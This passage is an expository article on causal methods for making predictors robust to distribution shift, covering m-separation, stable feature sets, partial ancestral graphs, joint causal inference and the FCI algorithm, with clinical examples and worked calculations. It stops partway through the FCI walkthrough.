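# Building Predictors That Stay Valid Under Distribution Shift When the Causal Graph Is Only Partly Known

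## Shifts, causal graphs and what a partial graph leaves open

A predictor is a rule for estimating an unknown quantity, the target, from measured quantities, the features. Analysts fit the rule to data from some settings and then apply it in others. A difference in the joint distribution of features and target between the two is called distribution shift, or dataset shift. It can make the predictor less accurate or systematically wrong. One defence, for analysts who know which of the processes that generate the variables may change, is to restrict the predictor to relations that those changes leave intact. Such a predictor is called shift-stable. Analysts identify these relations using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, but except in small systems they seldom know the whole graph.

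Hospital risk models show how the problem arises. The time of a blood test is informative, as well as the result. Staff draw most samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, while a test at an unusual hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests on which they compared the two, the timing of the orders predicted three-year survival more accurately than the results did, so a model fitted in those hospitals would benefit from using the timing.

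A relation learned at one institution may not hold at others. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one institution to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements. Features for the timing and frequency of measurement improved prediction for later patients at the same institution, reducing log loss, a penalty on probability given to the wrong outcome, by 0.0056. On 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals, the same features gave no clear benefit (log loss rose by 0.0011, with a confidence interval that includes zero), and they did slight harm when every hospital counted equally (a rise of 0.0034). Summaries of the patients' physiology remained useful at the other hospitals. These effects are small, and losing a benefit is less serious than a collapse in performance.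 Models trained on the many-hospital data did gain from the timing and frequency features, both within that data and at the single institution, so the failure was in the relation learned at the single institution rather than in the features themselves.

A sepsis model may learn to associate orders for lactate tests with sepsis, and its predictions then get worse when a new policy requires more frequent lactate tests. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives this example.

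### Mechanisms, environments and graphs

A **mechanism** is the process that generates one variable from its direct causes and noise. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) represents the mechanism for test orders as the conditional distribution P(test order | demographics, disease status). This distribution changes when clinicians change their ordering habits, but the biology by which a disease alters lactate levels does not. A **mutable variable** is one whose mechanism may change.

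An **environment** is a setting in which people collect data or use a model, such as a hospital. Source environments supply labelled training data, and target environments are where predictions are needed. A **context variable** records the environment or some aspect of it, and nothing in the measured system causes it. One example is the hospital's identity. Another, from *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016), is whether the government has banned the most violent computer games, in a study of violent games and aggression. An arrow from a context variable to a measured variable means that the measured variable's mechanism differs between environments.

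A causal graph needs a way to represent causes that nobody recorded. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses the example of diagnosing lung cancer from two recorded features, chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the data do not include smoking status. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so aspirin use is mutable. When smoking is left out of the graph, a double-headed arrow, cancer ↔ aspirin, replaces the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin. The result is an **ADMG** (acyclic directed mixed graph), in which single-headed arrows stand for direct causes, double-headed arrows stand for unmeasured common causes, and no sequence of single-headed arrows leads from a variable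 back to itself.

The use of such a graph is that one can read independences from it. Take any path between two variables, that is, any chain of edges that visits no variable twice, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the interior of the path is a *collider* on it if both neighbouring edges have an arrowhead at that variable, as V has in → V ← or in ↔ V ←. Now suppose that the values of some set Z of other variables are known. The path is open given Z if

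- no non-collider on the path belongs to Z, and
- every collider on the path belongs to Z or has a descendant (a direct or indirect effect) in Z.

If no path between the two variables is open, Z separates them, and they are independent given Z. This rule is called **m-separation**. In graphs without double-headed arrows it is usually called d-separation, and some authors use that name for both. For example, if a doctor chooses a treatment based only on a test result, the graph is disease → test result → treatment. Disease and treatment are associated across all patients but independent among patients with the same result, because the result is a non-collider and conditioning on it closes the path.

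### Why conditioning on a common effect creates dependence

The clause about colliders is the less intuitive half of the rule, and nearly every failure of stability comes from it. Suppose that in every hospital one patient in ten is deteriorating. Hospital R draws blood from everyone at night as a matter of routine. Hospital S does so only for patients who are deteriorating. The graph is

hospital → night test ← deterioration

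and the night test is a collider. Across all patients, deterioration is independent of the hospital: 10 per cent in each. Among patients who had a night test, 10 per cent are deteriorating at R and 100 per cent at S. Nothing about the illness differs between the hospitals. The dependence appears because a night test has two possible explanations, and once we know that it took place, ruling out one (there is no routine here) makes the other more probable. A model fitted to equal numbers of patients from R and S would put the risk after a night test at 18 per cent, which is wrong in both.

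Knowing an effect of the collider does much the same as knowing the collider. If the model's inputs leave out the test but include a nurse's note that usually follows one, the note is evidence that the test took place, so evidence for one explanation of the test again makes the other less likely.

A stable predictor needs a **stable set**, a set of features given which the target has the same distribution in all the environments considered. In terms of the graph, the set must m-separate the context variable from the target. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, call it a separating set and give an example in which choosing the most predictive features goes wrong. Of three blood measurements in mice, the first affects the second, which is the target, and the second affects the third. A drug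 acts on the first and the third. In untreated mice, the third measurement is the better predictor because its link to the target is less noisy. But it is a common effect of the drug and the target, so its relation to the target may change in treated mice, and predictions from it can be badly biased. The first measurement predicts less well in untreated mice but remains as accurate in treated mice, because the drug changes how the first measurement is generated but not the target's distribution given that measurement.

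Sometimes the recorded features contain no useful stable set. In the aspirin case, knowing either aspirin use or chest pain opens the route hospital → aspirin ↔ cancer, so the only stable set is the empty one, and the model can only predict the base rate for everybody. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a known model of pneumonia deaths that gave asthma patients a lower risk because the hospital had been admitting them straight to intensive care. If the data had included intensive-care admission, the model could have used it alongside asthma and severity, and a change of admission policy would not have altered that relation. Without the variable, the association between asthma and survival depends on the admission policy.

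### A four-variable example

An example small enough to work through by hand comes from a simulation by Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, a paper that proposes a procedure for learning stable predictors from partial graphs. The target is Y, the features are X1, X2 and X3, and U is an unmeasured common cause of Y and X1. The equations are

```
Y  = 0.5·X3 + 5·U + noise
X1 = α·U + noise
X2 = 0.2·Y − X1 + noise
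```

where X3, U and each noise term are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The coefficient α belongs to the mechanism of X1 and differs by environment. Subbaswamy and Saria train on two environments, with α = 4 and α = 8, and test on values from −5 to 17. Writing E for the context variable, the ADMG has the edges

E → X1, X3 → Y, Y ↔ X1, Y → X2, X1 → X2.

This is the aspirin case with one recorded cause of lung cancer added. Y corresponds to lung cancer, X1 to aspirin, X2 to chest pain, and U to smoking. The minus sign is there because aspirin relieves chest pain.

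With the full graph in hand, finding the stable sets is a matter of checking two paths from E to Y:

- E → X1 ↔ Y, on which X1 is a collider;
- E → X1 → X2 ← Y, on which X2 is a collider.

Given X3 alone, both paths are closed, because neither collider is in the set and X3 is not an effect of either, so {X3} is stable. Adding X1 opens the upper path, which runs through the double-headed arrow. Adding X2 instead opens both paths, the lower one because X2 is its collider and the upper one because X2 is an effect of X1. With both X1 and X2 added, the upper path is still open. The only nonempty stable set is therefore {X3}.

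Calculating the coefficients from the equations leads to the same conclusion. The covariance of Y and X1 is 0.05α, which arises entirely through U, and the variance of X1 is 0.01(α² + 1). Since X3 is independent of X1, a regression of Y on X1 and X3 gives X1 the coefficient 5α/(α² + 1), which depends on α and changes sign when α does. The same kind of calculation gives the results for the other feature sets.

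| Features used | Coefficient of | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | X3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1, X3 | X1 | 1.18 | 0.62 | −0.96 |
| X2, X3 | X2 | −1.34 | −0.68 | 0.79 |
| X1, X2, X3 | X1 | 1.52 | 0.85 | −0.53 |

Validation on held-out source data would not reveal the problem. A regression on X1 and X3, fitted to equal amounts of data from α = 4 and α = 8, gives X1 a coefficient of about 0.73. Its mean squared error is 0.058 at α = 4 and 0.023 at α = 8, compared with 0.26 for the predictor that uses X3 alone. At α = −5, the regression's error is 0.77, while the error of the X3-only predictor is still 0.26.

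The variance of Y is 0.2625, so the predictor based on {X3}, with an error of 0.26, explains only about one per cent of it. A stable predictor's error does not grow when α changes, but it can be large from the start. To improve on {X3} without giving up the stability guarantee, an analyst would have to find a way to use X1 and X2 other than as ordinary regressors.

### What independence tests leave undecided

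The discussion so far assumed that the graph was known. Suppose instead that an analyst has only data and independence tests, and finds that two variables, X and Y, are dependent. X may cause Y (X → Y), Y may cause X (X ← Y), or an unmeasured variable may cause both (X ↔ Y). All three graphs imply that X and Y are dependent, so no independence test on the two variables can distinguish them, however large the sample. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the measured variables are Markov equivalent, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one form its **Markov equivalence class**.

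In the four-variable example, the graph implies just two independences among the measured variables within a single environment: X1 is independent of X3, and X2 is independent of X3 given X1 and Y. Replacing X1 ↔ Y with X1 → Y gives a graph that implies the same two independences and no others, but its stable sets are different. If X1 causes Y, changes in the mechanism of X1 reach Y along E → X1 → Y, where X1 is a non-collider. {X3} is then unstable because it leaves that path open, and {X1, X3} is stable because conditioning on X1 blocks it. More generally, every set that contains X1 is stable in the second graph and unstable in the first, and every set without X1 is unstable in the second. No set of features, not even the empty one, is therefore stable in both. An analyst who has data from one environment and suspects that the mechanism of X1 may change cannot choose a set she knows to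 be stable unless she finds out what kind of edge joins X1 to Y.

Researchers use two further kinds of graph to keep track of what is settled and what is not. The first, the **maximal ancestral graph** (MAG), has at most one edge between any two variables. An ADMG can have two, X → Y and X ↔ Y, if X affects Y and something unmeasured affects both. A MAG keeps the ADMG's independences and its ancestral relations, meaning which variables are direct or indirect causes of which. *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion* (Maathuis and Colombo, 2015) explains how to read a MAG. Two variables share an edge if and only if no subset of the other measured variables makes them independent. On an edge between X and Y, a tail at X means that X is an ancestor of Y, and an arrowhead at X means that it is not. X → Y is therefore a weaker claim in a MAG than in an ADMG, because the effect may run through other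 measured variables and X and Y may also have an unmeasured common cause. For example, the ADMG with both edges has the same MAG as the ADMG with only X → Y.

Several MAGs can still be Markov equivalent, and a **partial ancestral graph**, or PAG, represents all of them at once. It has the same edges as every MAG in the class, with a tail or an arrowhead wherever all members agree on one. Where some members have a tail and others an arrowhead, the PAG has a **circle mark**. For two dependent variables and nothing else, the PAG is X ∘–∘ Y, which leaves both ends open. For the four-variable example in a single environment it is

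X3 ∘→ Y, X1 ∘→ Y, Y → X2, X1 → X2.

The arrowheads at Y are definite because X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent given Y, which happens only when Y is a collider. The circle at X1 means the edge could be X1 → Y or X1 ↔ Y, and the choice of features depends on which it is.

As the reading of MAGs implies, two variables joined by a definite arrow may also have an unmeasured common cause. The arrow is a **visible edge** if the independences rule this out. In the simplest case, X → Y is visible if some third variable has an edge with an arrowhead at X and no edge to Y. (A longer route to X from a variable with no edge to Y also counts, if it ends in an arrowhead at X and every variable in between is a collider on the route and a parent of Y.) In the PAG above, Y → X2 is visible because X3 has an edge into Y and none to X2. Suppose an unmeasured L caused both Y and X2. Making X3 and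 X2 independent would require knowing Y, to close X3 → Y → X2. But Y is a collider on X3 → Y ← L → X2, so knowing it would open that path. No set of measured variables would then separate X3 from X2, so the two would have to share an edge. They don't, so there is no such L. Within a single environment, no variable plays the role of X3 for X1 → X2, so that arrow is invisible, meaning the independences don't rule out an unmeasured common cause of X1 and X2.

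Adding the context variable E makes X1 → X2 visible, because E has an arrow into X1 and no edge to X2. It also resolves the circle at X1. If X1 caused Y, the distribution of Y would shift between environments, and in the true graph it does not. Mooij and colleagues illustrate the general point with their games example, where a cause and a hidden common cause look alike in data from one context but can be told apart with suitable context variables. The circle at X3 remains, since X3 → Y and X3 ↔ Y still imply the same independences. This ambiguity is harmless here because {X3} blocks both paths from E to Y in either case.

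So an unknown edge end may or may not affect which features a predictor can use, and an analyst cannot tell which just by seeing it in the graph. How much of the graph must she know before she can identify a stable predictor, and what can she still guarantee when data and background knowledge leave part of it open?

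## What has to be assumed before the data can help

The assumptions needed depend on which data are available. Labelled data from several environments show which relations have changed so far. Unlabelled data from the target environment, which contain the features but not the target variable Y, show which features have changed there. Neither shows how Y depends on the features in an environment where nobody has recorded Y, so an assumption has to fill that gap. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, test directly for a relation that is the same in every source environment, without learning a graph. The other two approaches in the table use the graph.

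| Data in hand | What the analyst must assume | Treated by |
|---|---|---|
| Several labelled environments and unlabelled target data | Faithfulness; one graph for all environments; context variables from outside the system; no direct effect on Y of the change from source to target | Magliacane and colleagues |
| Several labelled environments, no target data | Either: a relation that is invariant across the sources is also invariant in the target. Or: faithfulness, one graph, outside context variables, and future changes only in mechanisms on a declared list that omits Y | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (invariance); Subbaswamy and Saria (graph) |
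| One labelled environment and a declared list of mutable variables | Faithfulness; one graph; a complete list that omits Y | Subbaswamy and Saria |
| Several labelled environments and a few target labels | Some feature set has the same relation to Y in the sources and the target | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues |

With data from only one environment, the list of mutable variables comes entirely from prior knowledge, because the data contain no changes from which to learn it. A few target labels let the analyst test whether a relation assumed to be invariant still holds in the target environment, although a small sample will reveal only large departures. With unlimited target labels, she could ignore the source data.

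### When the shift acts on the target variable

Suppose an analyst wants to predict wound infection from diabetes. At the source hospital, 30 per cent of diabetic patients and 5 per cent of other patients develop an infection. The target hospital has sent records of diabetes but not of infection. At both hospitals, 20 per cent of patients are diabetic. Here are two models of the situation.

| | Infection rate at source: diabetic / other | Infection rate at target: diabetic / other | Arrow from hospital to infection? |
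|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% / 5% | 30% / 5% | No |
| Model B | 30% / 5% | 10% / 20% | Yes |

In model B, the target hospital might give diabetic patients preventive antibiotics and have poorer hygiene in its operating theatres. Both models fit all the available data, which are the labelled source records and the target's diabetes records. In both models, diabetes affects infection at both hospitals, the hospital is an outside variable, and there are no coincidental independences. Yet the models rank the target's patients in opposite orders. Any other pair of percentages would fit the data as well as 10 and 20, so the data don't constrain infection rates at the target. More source hospitals with rates of 30 and 5 per cent wouldn't change this.

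*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) defines a target quantity as transportable if it has the same value in every collection of models compatible with the source distributions and with the diagram of where the environments may differ. The infection rate among diabetic patients is not transportable if the diagram allows an arrow from hospital to infection. Without that arrow, model B is ruled out and the rate must be 30 per cent.

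Ruling out that arrow is a strong assumption, as Magliacane and colleagues acknowledge, but they think the task requires an assumption of this kind. How plausible it is depends on the application. In their genetics example, knocking out a gene directly affects only that gene's expression, so the assumption is reasonable for predicting the expression of any other gene. It also becomes easier to satisfy as analysts measure more variables, since "direct" means "not through any measured variable". If the records included antibiotics and theatre hygiene, the hospital's influence on infection could run through those two and leave no direct arrow.

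Even without target labels, the data can sometimes support the assumption that the hospital has no direct effect on infection. If it had one, it would also influence the effects of infection, such as fever. Suppose the analyst knows that infection causes fever, and finds that fever is independent of the hospital given some set of variables that contains neither infection nor any of its effects. Under faithfulness, the hospital then has no direct effect on infection. The test uses only the hospital, fever and the other recorded features, all of which are available at the target.

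Unlabelled data can also suffice under a different restriction. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) reviews the case in which Y causes the features and only the distribution of Y changes. Suppose a rapid test is positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of uninfected ones at every hospital. If half the tests at a new hospital are positive, the share p of infected patients satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is one half. Unlabelled data suffice even though the hospital has a direct effect on Y, because the analyst assumed that the test's accuracy is fixed. If instead the infection rate is fixed and the accuracy may change in any way, the problem is in general ill-posed. It becomes solvable if the form of the change is limited, for example if the features given Y may only shift and rescale.

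### Context variables from outside the system

Magliacane and colleagues take their assumptions about context variables from joint causal inference (JCI), a framework in which analysts pool data across environments and add the context variables to the graph. The most important assumption, which defines a context variable, is that no measured variable causes it. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. A disease causes symptoms, and patients go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. The true graph is disease → symptoms → clinic, so the clinic is independent of the disease given the symptoms. But an analyst who has ruled out arrows into the clinic can explain that independence only with clinic → symptoms → disease, which reverses the arrow between disease and symptoms.

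The mistake does no harm as long as clinics differ only in whom they admit, because the probability of disease given symptoms is then the same in all of them. But the analyst's graph also implies that this probability stays the same when the way symptoms arise changes, and it may not. If patients start taking a painkiller that masks their symptoms, a larger share of those without symptoms will have the disease, and the predictor will underestimate their risk.

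JCI also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both a context variable and a measured one. Regional wealth, for instance, might influence both which hospital a patient attends and how healthy the patient is. Magliacane and colleagues consider this assumption less crucial, and m-separation shows why. When a single context variable is at one end of a path, only the marks at the variables in between determine whether the path is open. Replacing hospital → X1 with hospital ↔ X1 keeps the arrowhead at X1, so the stable sets don't change. The explanation does change, because the hospital is no longer what altered X1. By contrast, X1 → hospital puts a tail at X1, so X1 is no longer a collider.

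The framework also requires that analysts can test independences involving any combination of context and system variables. According to *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025), some of these tests may be impossible even in principle when the context variables are not sufficiently independent of one another. For example, if the records contain both the hospital and its country, the country never varies within a hospital, so no test can isolate the effect of the country among patients of one hospital.

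### One graph, and no coincidental independences

Two environments share a graph if the same variables affect each other in both, though perhaps with different strengths. In the earlier example, a doctor treats patients on the basis of a test result (disease → test result → treatment). Suppose the task is to predict the disease, and the source hospitals differ in how readily they treat a given result, which adds an arrow hospital → treatment. The set {test result, treatment} is stable across these hospitals, because although conditioning on treatment opens the path at a collider, conditioning on the test result blocks it before it reaches the disease.

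At the target hospital, doctors also treat based on what they see at the bedside, without waiting for the test result. This adds an arrow disease → treatment, which creates the path hospital → treatment ← disease. That path is open whenever treatment is among the features, so the feature set that was stable in every source is unstable in the target. Using the test result alone would have been safe, but there was no reason in the source data to prefer it.

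Magliacane and colleagues make a somewhat weaker assumption than a shared causal graph. They assume that every conditional independence involving Y in the sources also holds in the target, because nobody can test this without target labels. The target may have additional independences. For example, if the target hospital treated everyone alike, the arrow from test result to treatment would disappear, and the assumption would still hold.

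A union graph can represent environments with different graphs by including every edge present in at least one of them. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) distinguishes this graph from the context-specific graphs. In the treatment example, a union graph over all the hospitals would contain disease → treatment and so reveal the danger, but nobody could learn that edge from the sources alone.

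Faithfulness is the assumption that an independence in the data reflects a separation in the graph rather than a coincidence. Suppose one source hospital admits sicker patients than another, which raises its death rate by three percentage points, but also has more nurses, which lowers it by three. The two death rates are equal, so a test finds that death is independent of the hospital, and a procedure that assumes faithfulness treats the base rate of death as stable. At a third hospital, with patients as sick as the first hospital's but without the extra nurses, the rate is three points higher than at the other two. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but approximate cancellation may look the same in a finite sample.

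### Two ways of reaching an unseen environment

With several source environments and no target data, the analyst can take the invariance route or the graphical route.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues divide the invariance assumption into two parts: some feature set S has the same relation to Y in all the source environments, and that relation also holds in the target. Only the first part can be tested with the source data. They believe that nobody can say anything useful about an unseen environment without an assumption like the second. For simplicity, they also assume that Y is a linear function of the features in S plus noise with the same distribution in every environment.

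If all this holds, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the regression of Y on S when an adversary may choose any target distribution that preserves the relation between S and Y. The regression's mean squared error is the noise variance under every such distribution, and the adversary can always make the remaining features uninformative once S is known. A regression that pools the sources and uses every feature may still do better when environments differ little. In one model, a feature is an effect of Y, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. The regression on S has the lower expected error if the average strength is zero. If the average is not zero, this advantage is certain only when the strength varies enough.

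The causal argument makes the second part plausible when environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y, because the direct causes of Y then form an invariant set in both the sources and the target. But other sets may also pass the test on the source data, and the method chooses the passing set with the smallest validation error. If the sources are all identical, every feature set passes, so the method uses all the features and the data provide no evidence for the claim of stability.

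Magliacane and colleagues give a case in which this choice goes wrong, using the same chain as in their mouse example, X1 → Y → X3. For illustration, let Y be X1 plus noise of variance 1, and let X3 be Y plus noise of variance 0.25. The sources differ only in an intervention on X1, so both {X1} and {X1, X3} have an invariant relation to Y. The larger set predicts much better in the sources. Its best formula, 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X3, has a mean squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for X1 alone. In the target environment, a drug raises X3 by 5 without affecting Y. The formula now overestimates Y by 4 on average and its error rises to 16.2, while the error of X1 alone remains 1. The mechanism of X3 never varied in the sources, so the invariance test had no basis for rejecting {X1, X3}.

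Subbaswamy and Saria describe a similar risk with chest X-rays. Suppose the hospitals in the training data use different equipment but the same imaging protocols. A model that is invariant across them may still depend on the protocol, and it could misdiagnose patients at a hospital that takes a different mix of front-to-back and back-to-front images. The developers would have no warning, because invariance across datasets doesn't show which kinds of change the model can withstand.

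On the graphical route, the analyst infers that a feature set separates Y from the changing mechanisms, and this separation holds under any further change in those same mechanisms. In the four-variable example, two environments with α = 4 and α = 8 are enough to justify {X3} at α = −5, because the graph doesn't depend on the value of α. The route doesn't protect against changes to other mechanisms. An analyst who learned the graph X1 → Y → X3 and listed only X1 as mutable would also select {X1, X3}, but she could at least check that list against what she knows about the drug. If she had unlabelled target data, she would see that X3 had risen relative to X1. Given that the drug has no direct effect on Y, the change must act on X3 itself, which rules out {X1, X3}.

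In return, the invariance route does not require faithfulness. But in the example of the two death rates, it fails for the same reason as the graphical route, because the equality between the sources does not hold at the third hospital.

### When prediction requires a full causal model

An analyst might wonder whether all this causal reasoning is avoidable, given a flexible enough learning method and sufficient data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that for a large enough family of shifts it is not. Their theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is the predicted value and the utility is the negative of the loss. If the agent has an optimal policy for every shift in the family, those policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution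 of all the variables that affect the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. The conditions are these:

- The decision does not influence the utility through the environment. A forecast that alters nothing qualifies. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to decisions that do have such an influence, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so at least some shifts call for a different policy.
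- The family includes all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, where those variables include every common cause. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant or the value plus 5. A mixture applies several such interventions with fixed probabilities.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that copes without this knowledge could simply ignore it, so the theorem covers that agent too.
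- The result holds for almost all tasks. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, for example a variable that affects only the variance of the utility and never its mean.

The proof works by finding the points at which the optimal decision changes. Suppose a predictor with no features scores one point for correctly guessing a binary Y, and Y = 1 has probability 0.8. An intervention leaves Y alone with probability q and otherwise sets it to 0. Guessing 1 is best when 0.8q exceeds 0.5, so the optimal guess switches at q = 0.625, and anyone who observes the switch can recover the original probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with another variable X held at 1, and then at 0, gives the probability of Y = 1 under each setting and so shows whether X affects Y.

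Richens and Everitt show that the causal model recovered from nearly optimal policies is approximate. When the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable utility) is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. The model may also miss weak causal relations. Conversely, a good approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem applies to ordinary supervised learning with a single feature X. Data from one environment do not generally reveal whether Y causes X, but a predictor that adapts optimally to changes in either variable must reflect whether it does. The learner therefore faces a causal discovery problem. Unlabelled target data can help, because if a known intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, then Y causes X.

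A stable predictor for one task can be justified without the full graph. The theorem covers a very large family of shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal less causal knowledge. The theorem also requires low regret, which the stable predictor doesn't achieve. At α = 4 in the four-variable example, the stable predictor based on {X3} has an error of 0.26, while a regression on X1 and X3 fitted to that environment has an error of about 0.025. To justify the stable predictor, the analyst needs to know only that X3 separates Y from changes in the mechanism of X1, and the circle at X3 can stay unresolved.

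The kind of robustness matters as well as the amount. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that the behaviour of agents that adapt to new goals in an unchanged environment can leave some causal relations undetermined, whereas the behaviour of agents that adapt to new environments does not.

### Bounds when no exact answer exists

Assumptions too weak to determine a target quantity may still limit its range. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) uses causal abstraction, a theory of maps between causal models that describe one system at different levels of detail. Here the source and target models are at the same level of detail. They have the same variables, graph and interventions, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. Standard transportability theory handles one causal question at a time and either gives a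 formula for the answer or shows that none exists. Felekis and colleagues instead look for a single map that takes every interventional distribution of the source to the corresponding one in the target. Such a map may not exist, even when several individual questions have exact answers.

When it does not, they find the best approximate map and convert its error into an interval for the target quantity. The interval is valid for every target whose mechanisms and noise lie within a stated distance of the source's, so it can be computed without target data. In tests on simulated data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when that distance was large enough to cover the actual shift. Without target data, an analyst has to guess the distance. The general interval may also be too wide to be informative, although specifying the direction of the shift in advance made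 it several times narrower where both versions were informative. The method no longer requires an exact formula, but it assumes a limit on the size of the shift and still assumes a shared graph. Its intervals are for the effects of interventions, such as the average outcome under a treatment, and do not directly bound a predictor's error.

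## Learning a partial graph from data pooled across environments

On the graphical route, the analyst has to learn whatever part of the graph prior knowledge does not supply. JCI lets her do this with algorithms that researchers designed for a single dataset, because a difference between environments becomes a dependence between two columns of one table. Mooij and colleagues describe four steps:

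1. Add context variables to each dataset, such as the hospital or whether the patients received a drug.
2. Stack the datasets into one table, in which each row keeps its context values.
3. Look for context variables that are exact functions of one another, and merge them or leave out some environments.
4. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the whole table, along with background knowledge about the context variables.

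Stacking the data without the context columns would create false links. Suppose one hospital has older patients and newer monitors than another, but age and monitor type are unrelated within each hospital. In the stacked table, older patients tend to have newer monitors. A test of age against monitor type given the hospital finds no dependence, but the algorithm can run that test only if the table has a column for hospital.

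Analysing each environment separately can produce conflicting results. If experimenters hold X2 at a fixed value in one environment, X1 and X2 are independent there even though X1 affects X2 everywhere else. An algorithm would need to know what the experimenters did to reconcile these results. A test on the pooled data that conditions on the context still finds the dependence, because it exists in the other environments.

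The third step matters because exact relations between columns violate faithfulness. In a widely used set of experiments on human immune cells, the experimenters added a general activator in every condition except the two in which they used the reagents PMA and β2CAMP. The activator column is therefore a function of the other two, so Mooij and colleagues merged all three into one variable. Dropping the activator column would have lost no information, but an effect of leaving out the activator would then have looked like an effect of PMA.

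### Three optional assumptions about context

JCI always assumes that a single causal model generates both the context variables and the measured variables. Its other three assumptions are optional, and the analyst decides which hold in each application.

| Assumption | Content | What the algorithm may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity | No measured variable causes a context variable | Put an arrowhead at V on every edge between a context variable C and a measured variable V |
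| Randomization | No unmeasured variable affects both a context variable and a measured one | Together with exogeneity, orient every such edge as C → V |
| Genericity | Unmeasured common causes link every pair of context variables, and no context variable causes another | Join all context variables by ↔ and skip the independence tests between them |

Exogeneity is easy to defend when the context is a variable like age, or an intervention that took place before anyone measured the system. It fails if the context is a treatment that a doctor chose after seeing the measurements.

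Assuming that a treatment was randomized can mislead an analyst even when a coin toss decided who received it. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who tosses a coin to choose which of two groups of plants gets sugar dissolved in water every day, while the other gets nothing. If the table has a column for the sugar but none for the water or the coin, an analyst who assumes randomization will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. With all three columns, she would reach the weaker but correct conclusion that sugar, water or both make plants grow. If she has only the sugar column, she can drop the randomization assumption, and the graph then leaves open whether sugar affects growth or merely accompanies something that does.

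Genericity is usually false as a causal claim, but assuming it saves computation. Mooij and colleagues prove that this assumption does not distort the rest of the graph if exogeneity and randomization hold and the context variables have no conditional independences among themselves. The analyst can check this last condition in the table. It holds, for example, when one environment is a baseline and each of the others switches on exactly one context variable, because knowing that one is on reveals that the others are off. If the experimenters instead tried every combination equally often, the context variables are independent, and the analyst can tell the algorithm to put no edges between them.

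### One label or several context variables

An analyst can always merge the context variables into a single environment label, but this often loses information. In the study of violent games and aggression, for example, a government ban might affect how much pupils play, a school programme might affect how aggressively they behave, and playing might affect aggression. If the ban and the programme have separate columns, the ban is independent of aggression given playing time and the programme, so playing time must be a non-collider between the ban and aggression. Because the ban is exogenous, its edge with playing time has an arrowhead at playing time. The edge between playing time and aggression must therefore have a tail at playing time, which gives playing → aggression. The same independence rules out an unmeasured common cause of playing and aggression.

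If a single label for the combination of ban and programme replaces both columns, that label directly affects both playing time and aggression. All three variables are then adjacent, and the table contains no independence that could be used to orient an edge, so the edge between playing time and aggression stays ∘–∘.

Separate context variables help only if different changes act on different parts of the system and someone recorded which change occurred where. A hospital label, for example, combines differences in equipment, staff and patients. If the analyst has nothing more specific, she can use only that label as a context variable.

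### Running FCI on the four-variable example

The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm learns a PAG from independence tests. It starts by joining every pair of variables with a ∘–∘ edge, then removes edges and replaces circles where the test results justify it. The following steps apply FCI to the four-variable example, first with data from one environment and perfectly accurate tests.

To find the skeleton, meaning the edges without their marks, FCI tests each pair for independence given nothing, then given one other variable, then two, and so on. When it finds an independence, it deletes the edge and stores the set that separated the pair. Here two of the six edges disappear: X1–X3, with the empty set, and X2–X3, with {X1, Y}. That leaves X3–Y, X1–Y, Y–X2 and X1–X2. (With unmeasured common causes, separating two variables may require knowing variables that are adjacent to neither, so FCI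 also runs a further round of tests. In this example it deletes nothing more.)

FCI then checks whether B is a collider on every chain A–B–C where A and C do not share an edge. By m-separation, B is a collider exactly when the set stored for A and C does not contain it. The set stored for X3 and X1 is empty, so Y is a collider on X3–Y–X1, and FCI puts an arrowhead at Y on both edges, giving X3 ∘→ Y ←∘ X1. The set stored for X3 and X2 contains Y, so Y is a non-collider on X3–Y–X2.

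Finally, orientation rules work out what these marks imply:

- The edge from X3 has an arrowhead at Y, but Y is a non-collider on X3–Y–X2. The edge between Y and X2 must therefore have a tail at Y, which gives Y → X2.
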